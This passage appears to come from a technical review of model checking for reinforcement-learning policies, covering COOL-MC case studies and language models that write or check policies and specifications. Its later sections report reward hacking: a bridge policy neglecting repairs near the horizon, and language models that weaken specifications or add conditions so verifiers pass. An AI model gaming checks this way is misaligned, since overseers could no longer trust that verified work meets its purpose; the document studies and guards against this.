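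On a 4 × 4 grid, RNN-ProVe estimated that 1.42% of memories led to a collision, compared with 1.44% from a much slower exhaustive method. Without the classifier, the estimate was 23.87%. On a 16 × 16 grid, RNN-ProVe estimated 0.79% in a fraction of a second, while the exhaustive method did not finish within 45 minutes. The stated error was 2.61 percentage points, so the guarantee only supports a violation rate below 3.4%, although the paper describes it as below 1%.

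That guarantee also assumes that the classifier is as accurate on random memories as on its test data, and that its errors carry over one for one to the final estimate. The second assumption is doubtful. On the 16 × 16 grid, the classifier accepted about one random memory in eight and had an error rate of 1.64%. If it wrongly accepted 1.64% of all the memories drawn, about 13% of those it accepted would be impossible.

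Even with a perfect classifier, RNN-ProVe's result would not be an accident probability, because the method gives every plausible memory the same weight, although the agent may have one of them on almost every visit and another almost never. The method is better suited to finding places where an agent's behavior depends dangerously on its past. Plain sampling of episodes is the right way to estimate the probability of an accident.

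### Making rare failures more common

Two techniques reduce the number of episodes needed to estimate the probability of rare failures. The first, importance splitting, divides the path to an accident into stages. Suppose a car has an accident only if it comes too close to another car, then skids, then fails to recover. If each stage has a 1% chance of happening once any earlier stages have happened, the probability of an accident is one in a million. The user runs 10,000 episodes, saves the roughly 100 states in which the car came too close, and starts 10,000 new runs from them. The user then does the same from the states in which the car skidded, and multiplies the fractions of runs that completed each stage to estimate the accident probability.

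If the runs were independent, 30,000 partial runs would give a standard error of about 17% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need about 33 million episodes for the same precision. The real error is usually larger because runs that start from the same saved state share their earlier steps.

Importance sampling changes the simulator's probabilities and then corrects the estimate for the change. Suppose a drone crashes if two sensors fail on the same flight, each with probability 0.001. If the user raises both probabilities to 0.1, about 1% of simulated flights crash. Each crash then counts as (0.001/0.1)² = 1/10,000 of a crash, so the estimated crash probability is still about one in a million.

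Altering the simulator can produce an estimate that is far too low if the user overlooks a cause of failure. Suppose that a gust of wind also brings down one flight in 100,000, and the user leaves its probability unchanged. About 90% of batches of 10,000 simulated flights will contain no such crash. Each of these batches gives an estimate of about one in a million with a small apparent error, while the true probability is eleven times higher. The other batches overestimate the probability by a factor of about ten, so the average over many batches is correct. If the altered simulator excluded gusts, even the average would be wrong. Splitting has the same weakness when accidents can bypass the chosen stages.

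Both techniques also need more than a standard simulator offers. Gymnasium requires only a reset function and a step function. For splitting, it must also be possible to save and restore states, including the agent's memory if it has one. For importance sampling, the simulator's probabilities must be known and adjustable. Both techniques are very useful for finding accidents, but an estimate from either should not support a safety claim on its own unless someone can show that no important route to failure is missing.

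### Which method to use

Exact checking is the best choice if someone can write a faithful model with discrete states and the induced chain fits into memory, which on a machine with 16 GB means up to about 100 million transitions. A few thousand episodes from the simulator should accompany the exact result, to catch errors in the model.

If the chain is too large or the states are continuous, abstraction is worth trying when the state consists of a few physical quantities with known equations. It is the right choice if failure must be impossible, or rarer than sampling could show. However, the bound may be too loose to show whether the requirement is met.

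In all other cases, including Atari games and most simulated robots, sampling is the only practical option. The lowest limit it can place on the probability of a violation is three divided by the number of episodes the developer has time to run. For Breakout, a night of computing gives 10,000 episodes, so the limit is at best 0.03%. If the requirement is stricter than that, the developer has to find more computing time, simplify the system or accept a weaker claim.

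## Policies checked outside games

Three studies from 2026 apply COOL-MC to sepsis treatment, platelet ordering for a blood bank and bridge maintenance. Dennis Gross, who is first author on the COOL-MC tool paper, wrote all three alone.

| | Sepsis | Platelets | Bridges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the model's numbers | about 17,000 patient records | average demand at one Dutch blood bank | mostly invented |
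| States in the MDP | 717 | 1,684,220 | 156,579 |
| States in the induced chain | 717 | 5,209 | 27,856 |
| Main result for the trained policy | patient survives: 0.8751 | stock is empty within 200 steps: 0.029 | a bridge fails within 20 years: 0.0355 |
| Best possible value | 0.8751 | about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 |

### Sepsis treatment

Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The first study uses the ICU-Sepsis benchmark by Choudhary and colleagues, which has five dose levels for each treatment, so the policy chooses among 25 actions at each step. The only reward is 1 for a patient who survives, judged by 90-day mortality.

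Gross describes the model as small enough to check directly, and checks the full MDP first. The highest survival probability any policy can achieve is 0.8751, and the lowest is 0.633, so treatment can change survival by at most 24 percentage points in this model. No policy can bring the probability of severe organ failure, meaning a score in the top quarter, below 0.4428. Gross calls this largely unavoidable. But the model starts patients in the mix of conditions found at admission, so the figure includes patients who arrive with severe organ failure as well as those who develop it during treatment. Storm's results for the individual states would separate the two groups.

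The trained policy matches the best possible survival probability, but its training relied heavily on optimal actions that were already known. The network first learned to copy an optimal policy computed by Storm, then trained for 25,000 episodes behind a shield that replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one. The result shows that a network can represent an optimal policy for this model, but it is no evidence that reinforcement learning would have found one unaided. This training method could not be used for a model too large to solve.

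In the chain, about 21.6% of patients survive without ever receiving fluids or vasopressors. The policy gives the maximum dose of fluids without vasopressors at some point in 54% of cases, and the maximum dose of both in 10%.

Gross warns that the clusters lose clinical detail and that the records, which date from 2001 to 2012, reflect older medical practice. He also repeats Choudhary and colleagues' warning that nobody should use the benchmark to guide treatment.

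### Platelet orders

The platelet model follows an earlier one by Haijema and colleagues for a regional blood bank in the north-east of the Netherlands, where demand is about 144 pools of platelets a week. One unit in Gross's model stands for four pools. The blood bank can store 30 units and can place orders only on weekdays. Demand is random, and its average depends on the day of the week.

Each day takes two steps in the PRISM model, one for the order and one for the demand, so the limit of 200 steps covers 100 days.

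The 2.9% probability of an empty stock within that time leaves out many shortages. The label "empty" is true when there are no platelets in stock, but the model processes the day's demand and the next delivery in the same step. For example, if the blood bank has 5 units, patients need 8, and 10 more are on order, then 3 units of demand go unmet. The next state has 10 units in stock, so "empty" stays false. The label can become true only if nothing was on order, which is always the case at weekends. To count every shortage, the model would need another variable that records whether demand exceeded the stock.

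The labels "empty" and "full" don't directly measure shortages or expiry, and the training record suggests that this omission matters. The best average cost was 47.13 per episode of up to 200 steps, with a cost of 5 for each missing unit and 1 for each expired unit. If shortages caused all of this cost, the blood bank would be short of about 38 pools in 100 days. If expiry caused all of it, the blood bank would throw away about 190 pools, or 9% of the amount patients need. Some of the cost may come from exploration during training.

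The best possible values also don't show how good a single policy could be. The lowest probability of a full inventory is 0, which a blood bank achieves by never ordering. Keeping the probability of an empty inventory as low as possible probably requires large stocks. Gross computed the two minimums separately, so there may be no policy that achieves both.

One of Gross's queries is more useful in practice. It gives the probability that the stock runs out within 200 steps without having fallen below five units beforehand. This probability is 0.015, about half of the total. Gross concludes that the other half of the cases come with a warning. But the query also excludes runs in which the stock fell below five, recovered, and then suddenly ran out, so the share of sudden cases is at least about half and may be higher.

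The limits Gross lists include data from a single region and a 20-unit cap on daily demand, which slightly distorts the rare days of very high demand. He adds that larger inventories or a finer division of shelf life could still make the chain too big.

### Bridge maintenance

The third model has three bridges, each rated from 9 (excellent) to 0 (failed) on the scale that US inspectors use. Every year, the policy chooses doing nothing, minor maintenance, major maintenance or replacement for each bridge, at costs of 0, 1, 2 and 4 units. The budget is 10 units for each four-year cycle. Gross based the deterioration rates for ratings 4 to 7 on published values for stay cables, and constructed the rest.

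Under the trained policy, at least one bridge reaches a critical rating of 2 or below with probability 11.9%, and at least one fails with probability 3.55%. Without maintenance, ratings drop by at most one level a year, so a bridge must become critical before it fails. About three in ten runs with a critical bridge therefore end in failure.

Gross also tested whether the policy neglects bridges towards the end of the 20 years, which the reward encourages. Each year without a failure earns 1 minus a twelfth of the maintenance cost, except the last year, which earns nothing whatever happens. In the second-to-last year, replacing a bridge reduces the reward by a third, so it raises the expected reward only if the bridge would otherwise fail with a probability above one third.

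For the test, Gross changed the year in the network's input so that the policy always acted as if it were in the last budget cycle. The failure probability rose from 3.55% to 7.5%, which he describes as evidence of reward hacking, meaning that the policy exploits a gap between the reward and its purpose. However, he notes that fixing the year to any other cycle gave the same result as the original policy. If neglect in the last cycle caused many of the failures, removing it should have lowered the probability. The probability likely stayed the same because a bridge rated 5 or higher at the start of that cycle can't fail before the cycle ends. The neglect appears to be real, but the harm would come after year 20, which the model does not cover.

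Gross points out that the model treats ratings as exact, while real inspectors often disagree by several points.

### What is real in each study

Only the sepsis model takes its transition probabilities from records of individual cases. The platelet model uses real average demand, but the shape of the random variation is an assumption. Little in the bridge model is real beyond its subject and rating scale. None of the three policies has been used in practice.

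Gross argues that a small model can still be useful for debugging, because a fault such as neglect near the end of the horizon is a property of the policy and may also appear in similar environments. This is a good argument if a policy trained for real use is then run in a simplified model. But the bridge policy learned from the invented rates, so its faults are not evidence of how anyone maintains real bridges.

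All the studies in this section come from Gross, either alone or with colleagues at Simula, a research laboratory in Oslo. No hospital, blood bank or bridge authority ran any of the experiments, and Gross leaves cooperation with clinicians and bridge engineers to future work. Other groups, including Bacci and Parker and the developers of Trainify, have checked trained policies with other tools. Gross also cites 2022 work by Dong, Zhao and Huang that applied probabilistic model checking to robots controlled by deep reinforcement learning. A study of COOL-MC by an independent team working with a real operator would provide much stronger evidence than another case study by its developers. The code is public, so outsiders can at least repeat the calculations.

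### Tracing a result to its cause

A bad probability does not show which part of the policy is responsible. Most of COOL-MC's methods for finding out change the policy in one respect, rebuild the chain and compare the results.

Feature pruning cuts one input off from the network by setting all its outgoing weights to 0. This has the same effect as always feeding the network a 0 for that input, which can be misleading. For example, the cautious taxi from the section on abstraction parks after its first job if it has two units of fuel or less, and it gets stranded with probability 0.1225. If we prune the fuel input, the network always treats the tank as empty, so the taxi always parks after its first job and the probability falls to 0.0361. This makes the fuel input look harmful, but the probability falls only because the taxi no longer does second jobs.

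Something similar may have happened in the platelet study. When Gross pruned the input for the oldest stock, an empty inventory became slightly less likely and a full one 37% more likely. He attributes the first change to "minor decision noise". But a policy that reads the oldest stock as 0 may order more, which would explain both changes.

Pruning the input for the freshest stock had a much larger effect, raising the probability of an empty inventory more than elevenfold, to about 0.33. This is surprising, because a policy that underestimates its stock should order too much. The orders may have become too large for the storage space. COOL-MC replaces an unavailable action with the first available one in alphabetical order, which here means ordering nothing. Counting these replacements would show whether this happened.

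Permutation shuffles the values of one feature among the states and measures how often the policy's action changes. Unlike pruning, it uses only values that occur in the model and gives a separate result for each state. COOL-MC can then label each state with its most important feature, so that PCTL queries can refer to that feature. However, shuffling can create impossible combinations, such as the blood pressure of one case with the drug doses of another.

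For the bridges, Gross instead measured how strongly the network's output reacts to a small change in each input. The average was 2.09 for the rating of bridge 1, 1.28 for bridge 2 and 0.88 for bridge 3. Even when only bridge 3 was in poor condition, the output's sensitivity to its rating ranked sixth among the seven inputs. Gross calls this a potential gap in the policy. But the policy's most common action gives bridge 3 major maintenance and the others minor maintenance, so bridge 3 may be repaired enough whatever its rating. Computing the failure probability separately for each bridge would show whether the low sensitivity is a problem.

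Counterfactual replacement substitutes one action for another wherever the policy chooses the first. Gross replaced every order of 14 units, which the policy chose in 11.8% of the reachable states, with an order of 6. The probability of an empty inventory fell only from 0.029 to 0.0287. He concludes that the policy places these orders when there is already enough stock. The change could also be small because the policy rarely places them, since 11.8% of states need not mean 11.8% of days. Another possible reason is that an order of 6 also arrives the next morning, so the label "empty" stays false with either order.

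In the bridge study, Gross replaced all minor maintenance with major maintenance, and the probability of using up the budget rose from about 1 in a million to 22 in a million. That increase is surprisingly small, given that the policy's most common action now costs 6 units instead of 4, out of a budget of 10. COOL-MC may again have replaced actions that exceeded the remaining budget, this time with doing nothing. The probability of bridge failure after the change would be more informative, because it would include the effect of skipped repairs. Probabilities this small are also close to Storm's default tolerance, so it would be sensible to recompute them with `--exact`.

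### Looking inside the network

The methods above treat the network mostly as a box with inputs and outputs. Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, look at the individual neurons. They first build the induced chain for a safety property and collect its states. Then they run the network on these states and record how active each neuron is. The co-activation of two neurons is the correlation between their activities:

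W(i, j) = Corr( A(i, S), A(j, S) )

where A(i, S) lists the activity of neuron i over the set of states S. In the resulting graph, each neuron is a node and each correlation is the weight of a link.

Two standard algorithms then analyse the graph. PageRank, developed to rank web pages, gives a high score to neurons with strong links to other high-scoring neurons. The Louvain algorithm divides the graph into communities, which are groups of neurons with stronger links to each other than expected by chance.

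The user can compare the graphs for different sets of states, such as those relevant to two different safety properties. The user can also separate critical states from the rest. A state is critical if the network's scores for its best and worst actions are far apart, because the choice of action then matters a lot. Gross and Spieker call the results "semi-global" explanations because they cover more than one state but less than the whole policy.

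A correlation doesn't prove that a neuron causes safe behavior, because two neurons can be active together without either affecting the action. But correlations do identify candidates, and a developer can switch off each one and check the policy again, much as pruning does for inputs.

### The sepsis policy and its earlier doses

The sepsis study is the clearest example of an explanation that raises a concern about a policy with a perfect result. The policy's survival probability equaled the optimum. Gross then pruned each of the 47 inputs in turn and recomputed the survival probability. It dropped most when the pruned input was the total dose of fluids over the previous four hours.

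Permutation gave the same result. The earlier dose was the most important feature in 93.4% of states. Gross labelled these states and found that the probability of reaching at least one of them is 1. This probability adds little, because almost any patient would pass through one of these states. The expected share of decisions made in them would be a better measure.

He concludes that the policy may have learned simply to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's changing condition. This does no harm in the model, because doses and conditions are correlated in the records. If another hospital gave fluids more freely, the same dose might go with a healthier patient, and the policy could choose the wrong treatment.

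The evidence for this habit is incomplete. A ranking shows which feature matters most, but not how much the other 46 matter together. The network only had to learn which action belongs to each of about 700 cluster centres, and the earlier dose may just be a convenient way to tell them apart. If the inputs were not on a common scale, a dose in millilitres could dominate because its numbers are large.

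The explanation could be tested by training another network without the earlier dose and checking it in the same model. If survival stays at 0.8751, the other features are sufficient, and the developer can use the new network. If it falls, the dose contains information that the other features lack. A second test is to keep a patient's condition fixed, vary the earlier dose and see whether the recommended treatment changes with it. Doctors could then judge whether the changes make sense. Gross suggests retraining with a different loss function to reduce the reliance on this feature.

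### Language models as the policy

In October 2025, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb used COOL-MC to check how five small open language models chose actions in three tasks. For Frozen Lake, the prompt describes the grid, holes, slippery ice and goal, and gives the agent's current position. The model must answer with one of four directions.

| Policy | Frozen Lake: falls into the water | Taxi: runs out of fuel | Stock market: goes bankrupt |
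|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-r1:1.5b | 0.98 | 0 | unfinished after 5 hours |
| llama3.2:3b | 0.97 | 1 | 0.15 |
| gemma3n:e4b | 0.96 | 1 | 0 |
| gemma3:4b | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| mistral:v0.3-7b | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Trained network | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |

On Frozen Lake, four of the language models were hardly better than an agent that picks every direction at random, which falls into the water with probability 0.986.

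The fifth, Mistral, never falls in, but its chain has only four states and ten transitions. This is the chain of an agent that always moves up and slides back and forth along the top row. It can't reach the frisbee, which is at least six moves away. A second query, for the probability of reaching the frisbee, would have shown this.

The zeros in the taxi task have a similar problem. In the prompt, the language model's only goal is to reach the petrol station, and its only actions are four directions, with no way to pick up a passenger. A model that follows the prompt can avoid running out of fuel but can't complete a job, whereas the trained network completes two. For deepseek-r1, the result also depends partly on the program that converts replies into actions. Two of the replies for its six states were invalid, so the program supplied a default action.

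In the stock market, a trader who never buys can't go bankrupt. The chains for gemma3n and Mistral both have 48 states and 140 transitions, so the two models may well have followed the same very simple policy. The study did not check whether any model reached the goal of increasing the starting capital to 50.

The method works only if the language model has no memory and always gives the same reply to the same prompt. Many language-model agents don't meet these conditions. COOL-MC checks the full distribution for random policies, but Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb could not do this for the language models' replies because Ollama, the program that ran the models, did not provide the probabilities.

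The poor results are weak evidence of how larger language models would perform, because the tested models had to run on a single machine. The results also depend on the prompts, which Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb did not try to optimise.

### Language models that write the network

Asking a language model for an action in every state is slow. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross instead has a language model write all the weights of a small neural network, which acts as the policy. The language model receives the PRISM code, the property, a description of the task and the size of the network. Along with the weights, it lists 5 to 20 states and the action it intends for each, so that a program can catch mistakes in the weights before Storm runs.

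Storm computes the best probability that any policy can achieve, and a network passes only if its probability is within 0.0001 of this value. If the network fails, the language model receives the computed probability and a sample of the network's decisions, and edits the weights. In an optional earlier step, the language model receives the states where its network's action is not optimal.

Gross tested two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, on Frozen Lake, the taxi task and the stock market, running each combination three times. All 18 networks achieved the best possible probability at the first attempt. This is a large improvement over the 2025 results, but the language models were different and had the complete PRISM code, so it's unclear which change mattered. Gross also can't rule out that the models had seen these public benchmarks during training.

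Checking the chain and counting correct actions gave very different results. Two of the taxi networks chose an optimal action in only 39% of states and still completed both jobs with probability 1, because their mistakes did not affect the outcome from the initial state. Gross also added a safety requirement that, until both jobs were complete, the taxi must never have less than four units of fuel while carrying a passenger. One network satisfied it with probability 1 although only 37.9% of its actions were optimal. After the language model corrected that network using the list of optimal actions, 98.4% of its actions were optimal, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. One round of feedback from Storm restored it to 1.

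That was the only one of 24 runs in which Storm's feedback led to a repair. The study is therefore good evidence that model checking detects faulty networks, but weak evidence that language models can reliably repair them from the feedback.

The networks did not always generalise either. Gross took the six taxi networks made for two jobs and checked them in a model with three. Four completed the third job with probability 1, and the other two with probability 0. All six had been perfect on the original task, which ended before the faulty decisions could affect the result.

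Having the language model write the weights took between 1 and 12 requests per run on average, depending on the task and the model, instead of one request per state. The main difficulty was counting, and 40 of the 95 replies gave a network of the wrong shape, usually because a table of weights had a few rows too many or too few. This limits the method to small networks, and the largest in the study had two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

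If the full MDP is too large for Storm to solve, a developer could have Storm check each network against a fixed threshold, such as a failure probability of at most 1%, instead of the best possible probability.

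## Using language models to find properties worth checking

A model checker evaluates only the formulas a user enters, so someone has to think of them first. Gross's platelet study has no query for days when demand exceeded the stock, and the Frozen Lake check of language models has no query for reaching the frisbee. Each would have taken a few extra lines of PRISM. Language models are trained on text that covers many ways taxis, hospitals and bridges can fail. They can produce dozens of candidate formulas in a minute, but it is difficult to tell which ones are worth checking.

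### Translating, proposing and following up

A language model could do three different jobs here. The easiest to judge is translating a requirement already written in English into PCTL or LTL, because a reviewer can compare the formula with the original sentence.

Proposing requirements that nobody wrote down is harder. A proposed formula can't be compared with a written requirement, so a person who knows the task has to decide whether the formula matters.

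Following up means using earlier results to choose the next property to check. If a probability is higher than expected, or the failing runs have something in common, the language model has to turn that observation into a new query. Engineers do this routinely when they debug. To do it well, the language model has to read the results correctly.

### A loop of proposals and checks

The jobs fit together in a loop:

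1. The language model receives the PRISM file with its variables, rules and labels, a description of the task, and a list of what the agent observes. It doesn't need the agent's network.
2. It proposes formulas, each with its meaning in English and a guess at the value.
3. A parser rejects formulas with syntax errors or unknown names and sends the error messages back.
4. A filter computes the lowest and highest value of each query over all policies in the MDP. If the two are equal, the query says nothing about this particular policy, and the filter removes it.
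5. Another filter checks whether the condition of each implication ever becomes true in the induced chain. If it doesn't, the property is vacuous.
6. Storm computes the remaining queries on the induced chain.
7. Surprising values go back to the language model together with some failing runs, and it proposes again.

For a formula with a threshold, step 4 needs only the worst case over all policies, as *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) notes.

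If the full MDP is too large for step 4, one can instead compute the query for a few crude policies, such as the parked taxi. If they all give the same value as the trained policy, the query is probably uninformative.

A list of what the filters removed is worth keeping. If no policy can ever crash, the modeller may have forgotten to include crashes in the model. The most important fact about a policy can also be that a condition never becomes true, as with the parked taxi, which never has a passenger.

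### One round on the taxi

The round below is an illustration. No language model wrote these formulas, but the values are correct for the taxi following its simple policy on the four-cell road.

| Proposed query | Meaning | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| `P=? [ F "collision" ]` | the taxi ever collides | the parser rejects it, because the model has no such label |
| `P=? [ F ("done" & fuel>1) ]` | it finishes both jobs with more than one unit of fuel left | 0 for every policy, because the jobs take at least nine units |
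| `P>=1 [ G ((x=3 & !onboard & jobs=0) => P>=0.9 [ F x=0 ]) ]` | if it reaches the station empty before its first job, it drives back | vacuous, because this policy never gets there empty |
| `P=? [ F jobs=1 ]` | it finishes at least one job | 0.9999996 |
| `P=? [ F ("stranded" & onboard) ]` | it gets stranded with a passenger in the car | 0.2623 |

The last value is surprising. The probability of being stranded at all is 0.2639, so more than 99% of strandings happen with a passenger in the car. An engineer who saw only the first figure might have assumed the stranded taxi was empty.

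The next step is to show the language model a batch of failing runs. One failing run refutes a property of ordinary software, but here the property limits the probability of failure to 0.05. A run with exactly two traffic jams has probability 0.9⁸ × 0.1² ≈ 0.0043, so the probabilities of at least 12 such runs must be added together to exceed the limit.

There are 45 ways to have exactly two jams in ten attempts. In 21 of them, both jams happen before the taxi gets back to the rank, and it then picks up its second passenger with two units of fuel for a three-cell drive. This suggests a follow-up query:

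`P=? [ F (x=0 & !onboard & jobs=1 & fuel<3) ]`

Its value is 0.1481. The simple policy always picks up a passenger at this point, so in about one in seven shifts it accepts someone it cannot deliver. None of the three original requirements covers this. The cautious taxi from the section on abstraction, which parks in this situation, gets stranded with a passenger in only 11.4% of shifts.

### What a bad proposal can do

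Storm computes the same value for a formula whether a person or a language model wrote it, so a badly chosen property can make the result irrelevant but not false.

A reported violation can be a false alarm if the system was never meant to satisfy the property. *Specula* (2026), which checks system software, reports a case in which another language-model agent assumed that a program verifies a certificate. The protocol does not guarantee this, so the violation the model checker found was not a bug.

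False reassurance is worse than a false alarm because nobody investigates it. If the language model describes `P=? [ F<=12 "stranded" ]` as "the taxi gets stranded", it leaves out the 12-step limit, so the result of 0.0083 is correct for the formula but not for the description. A person has to read the formula and the definitions of its labels.

The protection also disappears if the language model writes more than formulas. Delgrange proposes a loop in which the language model also writes PRISM programs, based on what the agent has observed, and Storm checks them. If a program contains a mistake, Storm analyses the wrong environment, and the result may be false for the real one. Mistakes in labels can cause the same problem, so it is safer for people to define both the programs and the labels.

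When sampling is the only way to check an agent, testing more proposed properties also lowers the overall statistical confidence unless the number of episodes grows. With the Bonferroni correction, estimating a hundred probabilities to within 0.01 takes 41,471 episodes, compared with 18,445 for one. The correction assumes that the user fixed the queries in advance. If an odd pattern in the episodes prompted a follow-up query, that query needs new episodes, because the pattern may have arisen by chance.

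### Translation into logic

In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) used a language model to translate plans from PlanBench, a public benchmark, into formal models and LTL formulas. The model checker NuSMV then determined whether each plan was valid.

| Language model | Method | Outputs that could not be parsed | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
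| GPT-4o | through logic | 34.61% | 52.06% |
| GPT-4o | direct judgment | 0% | 80.37% |
| GPT-5 | through logic | 6.87% | 95.89% |
| GPT-5 | direct judgment | 0% | 99.59% |

If unparsed outputs count as errors, GPT-5's accuracy with the logic-based method falls to about 89%. The method was therefore less accurate than asking either language model directly, and with GPT-5 it also took three times as long. It does produce a formal model and a formula that people can inspect. But the formula only had to state that the plan eventually reaches its goal, so most of the difficulty lay in writing the formal model. Ramani and colleagues also found that some of GPT-5's formal models passed verification without fully reflecting the plan.

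Wrong meaning is harder to catch than wrong syntax, because the parser in the loop accepts anything well formed. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which language models wrote descriptions in PDDL, a language for describing planning tasks. Most of the descriptions were well formed, but only 24.8% to 34.2% had the right meaning.

Neither result concerns probabilities. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) comes closer, with a pipeline that turns free text into queries for the statistical model checker UPPAAL SMC. These queries estimate the probability that something happens within a time limit. They have no nested thresholds like the one in the taxi's passenger requirement. People also tend to make mistakes with nested thresholds.

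The alternative is to restrict the English that users can write. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) extends FRET, a requirements tool in which the user writes sentences in a fixed pattern and a template supplies the formula for PRISM. To test the templates, the tool generates random models, works out the expected result for each pattern separately, and compares it with PRISM's result.

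A similar comparison can catch a language model's mistakes. If the model translates the same sentence several times and the formulas have different values on the same chain, at least one of them is wrong. For example, "The taxi runs out of fuel on the road" could become `F "empty"`, with value 0.6126, or `F "stranded"`, with value 0.2639. An engineer who saw this gap would then check the labels. Matching values are weaker evidence, since all the translations may contain the same mistake.

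### Evidence from trained agents

*Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on trained reinforcement-learning agents. Gross and Spieker trained a robot to clean rooms, avoid collisions and save energy, in an environment they had kept private so that the language model could not have seen it. After checking the policy with Storm, they extracted every state in which the policy's action could lead directly to a violation. They gave GPT-4-turbo a description of the environment, the state and the action, and asked it to explain what went wrong and suggest another action. They then forced the policy to take the suggested actions, rebuilt the chain and checked it again. For comparison, a baseline replaced each bad action with the policy's second choice.

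| Violation | Original policy | Language model, given English | Language model, given PRISM code | Second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs out of energy | 0.603 | 0.406 | 0.422 | 0.660 |
| Charges wrongly | 0.018 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Changes room wrongly | 0.023 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Idles wrongly | 0.023 | 0 | 0.050 | 0 |

When given a description in English, the language model clearly beat the baseline on energy and tied with it on the other three. With the PRISM code, it made wrong idling more than twice as likely. Wording also mattered a lot, as a description written specifically for the energy problem lowered that probability to 0.265. Gross and Spieker judged about three quarters of the first 44 explanations for energy failures correct, but acknowledge that this judgment may be subjective.

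The method only repairs mistakes that the agent can still avoid one step before the violation. The paper also doesn't report the robot's reward after the repairs, so some of the improvement could come from the robot cleaning less. For property discovery, the main limitation is that people wrote all four queries. The language model used the failures found by the checker to propose actions, which is close to following up on those failures, but it was never used to propose properties.

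A language model also needs to understand the environment to propose good properties. Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, measured this understanding with questions about seven small MDPs, using Storm to compute the correct answers. The questions covered, for example, the best and worst action in a state, how likely success still was, and whether a group of states contained a dead end.

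| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.70 |
| Random answers | 0.51 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.43 |

Qwen's scores varied widely between tasks. It scored 0.99 on the wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle and 0.98 on the water-jug puzzle, both famous enough to appear many times in its training text. On a job-shop scheduling task it scored 0.59, compared with 0.53 for random answers. The hardest questions across all models were about dead ends and worst actions, which anyone looking for safety properties needs to recognise.

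The scores are rough. In four of the seven environments, every score for choosing the more promising or the safer of two states is either 0 or 1, which suggests that each of these questions had only one test case. According to the paper, a probability counts as correct only if it equals Storm's value, yet random answers scored between 0.45 and 0.75 on that question, so the grading probably gave partial credit. The questions also concern the best possible behavior in each MDP and don't involve a trained policy.

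*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) studies something closer to proposing properties. Language-model agents act in grid worlds, learn afterwards only whether there was danger, and write safety rules in English from this signal. Agents without the signal consistently failed, so background knowledge alone was not enough. The rules covered only kinds of failure the agents had already experienced. A model checker could find dangerous runs before any agent experiences them, but only if somebody has already defined a label for the danger.

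Apparently no one has published an experiment in which a language model proposes formulas for a trained reinforcement-learning policy, a model checker evaluates them, and the researchers count the faults that existing properties had missed. Delgrange's loop is the closest design, but it remains a proposal. A first test would take little work, because the published case studies already contain known gaps. One could give a language model the platelet model without the discussion of its labels and check whether the output identifies that "empty" misses most weekday shortages.

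### Evidence from software

The idea is much further developed in software verification. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents BMC-Agent, in which language models propose specifications for each function of a program and a bounded model checker looks for violations within a limited number of steps.

In the paper's example of this loop, a function reads four bytes from an address. The language model first proposes that the address must not be null. The checker finds a violation in which fewer than four bytes are readable at the address. BMC-Agent finds no caller in the rest of the program that passes such an address, so the language model tightens the condition to require four readable bytes. Under this condition, the checker proves the function safe.

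Sun and colleagues ran BMC-Agent on 600 functions of VibeOS, an operating system written largely by language models. BMC-Agent reported 43 possible bugs, of which manual review confirmed 21. FM-Agent, which relies on a language model's reasoning instead of a model checker, reported 120, of which 20 were confirmed. The model checker therefore reduced false alarms without finding many more bugs. The two tools mostly found different bugs.

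On a subset of 47 functions, the full system found 11 confirmed bugs. It found only one without the feedback step that judges whether a violation could occur in the real system and prompts repairs to the specifications.

But these results may not carry over to trained agents. All but one of BMC-Agent's confirmed bugs were numerical errors or invalid memory accesses, which are wrong in almost any C program. There is no standard list of errors like these for policies, because correct behavior depends on the task. For example, whether a taxi may refuse a passenger depends on the company. The nearest equivalent in VibeOS to breaking a task-specific rule is a function that doesn't do what its documentation says, such as one that reports success after a partial failure. FM-Agent found six bugs of this kind and BMC-Agent found none.

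A language model can make any counterexample disappear by adding a condition that excludes it. To guard against this, BMC-Agent accepts a new condition on a function's inputs only if a solver finds no known caller that violates it. A similar safeguard would be useful for policies.

In the taxi example, the corrected passenger requirement, that whoever is on board gets out within six steps with probability at least 0.9, fails because the taxi sometimes sets off with too little fuel. Changing the requirement's condition from `onboard` to `onboard & fuel>3` makes the formula true without fixing the taxi's behaviour. Before accepting the change, a guard like BMC-Agent's would compute `P=? [ F (onboard & fuel<=3) ]`, the probability of reaching a state that the new condition excludes. That probability is 0.999, so the guard would reject the change.

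### Rewards for weak specifications

If a language model is rewarded whenever a verifier accepts the specifications it writes, the easiest way to earn the reward is to write specifications that require very little of the program. In *Re:Form* (2025), a model trained this way on Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, learned to write specifications so weak that any program of the right form would satisfy them. *Re:Form* then added a reward based on which specifications logically imply others, since a specification that implies another is at least as strong.

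*SpecRL* (2026) gives no reward for empty annotations such as `ensures true`, which places no constraint on the result, or `requires false`, which no call can satisfy. Without this rule, an empty annotation that passes could receive more reward than a meaningful one that fails, and training would favor empty annotations.

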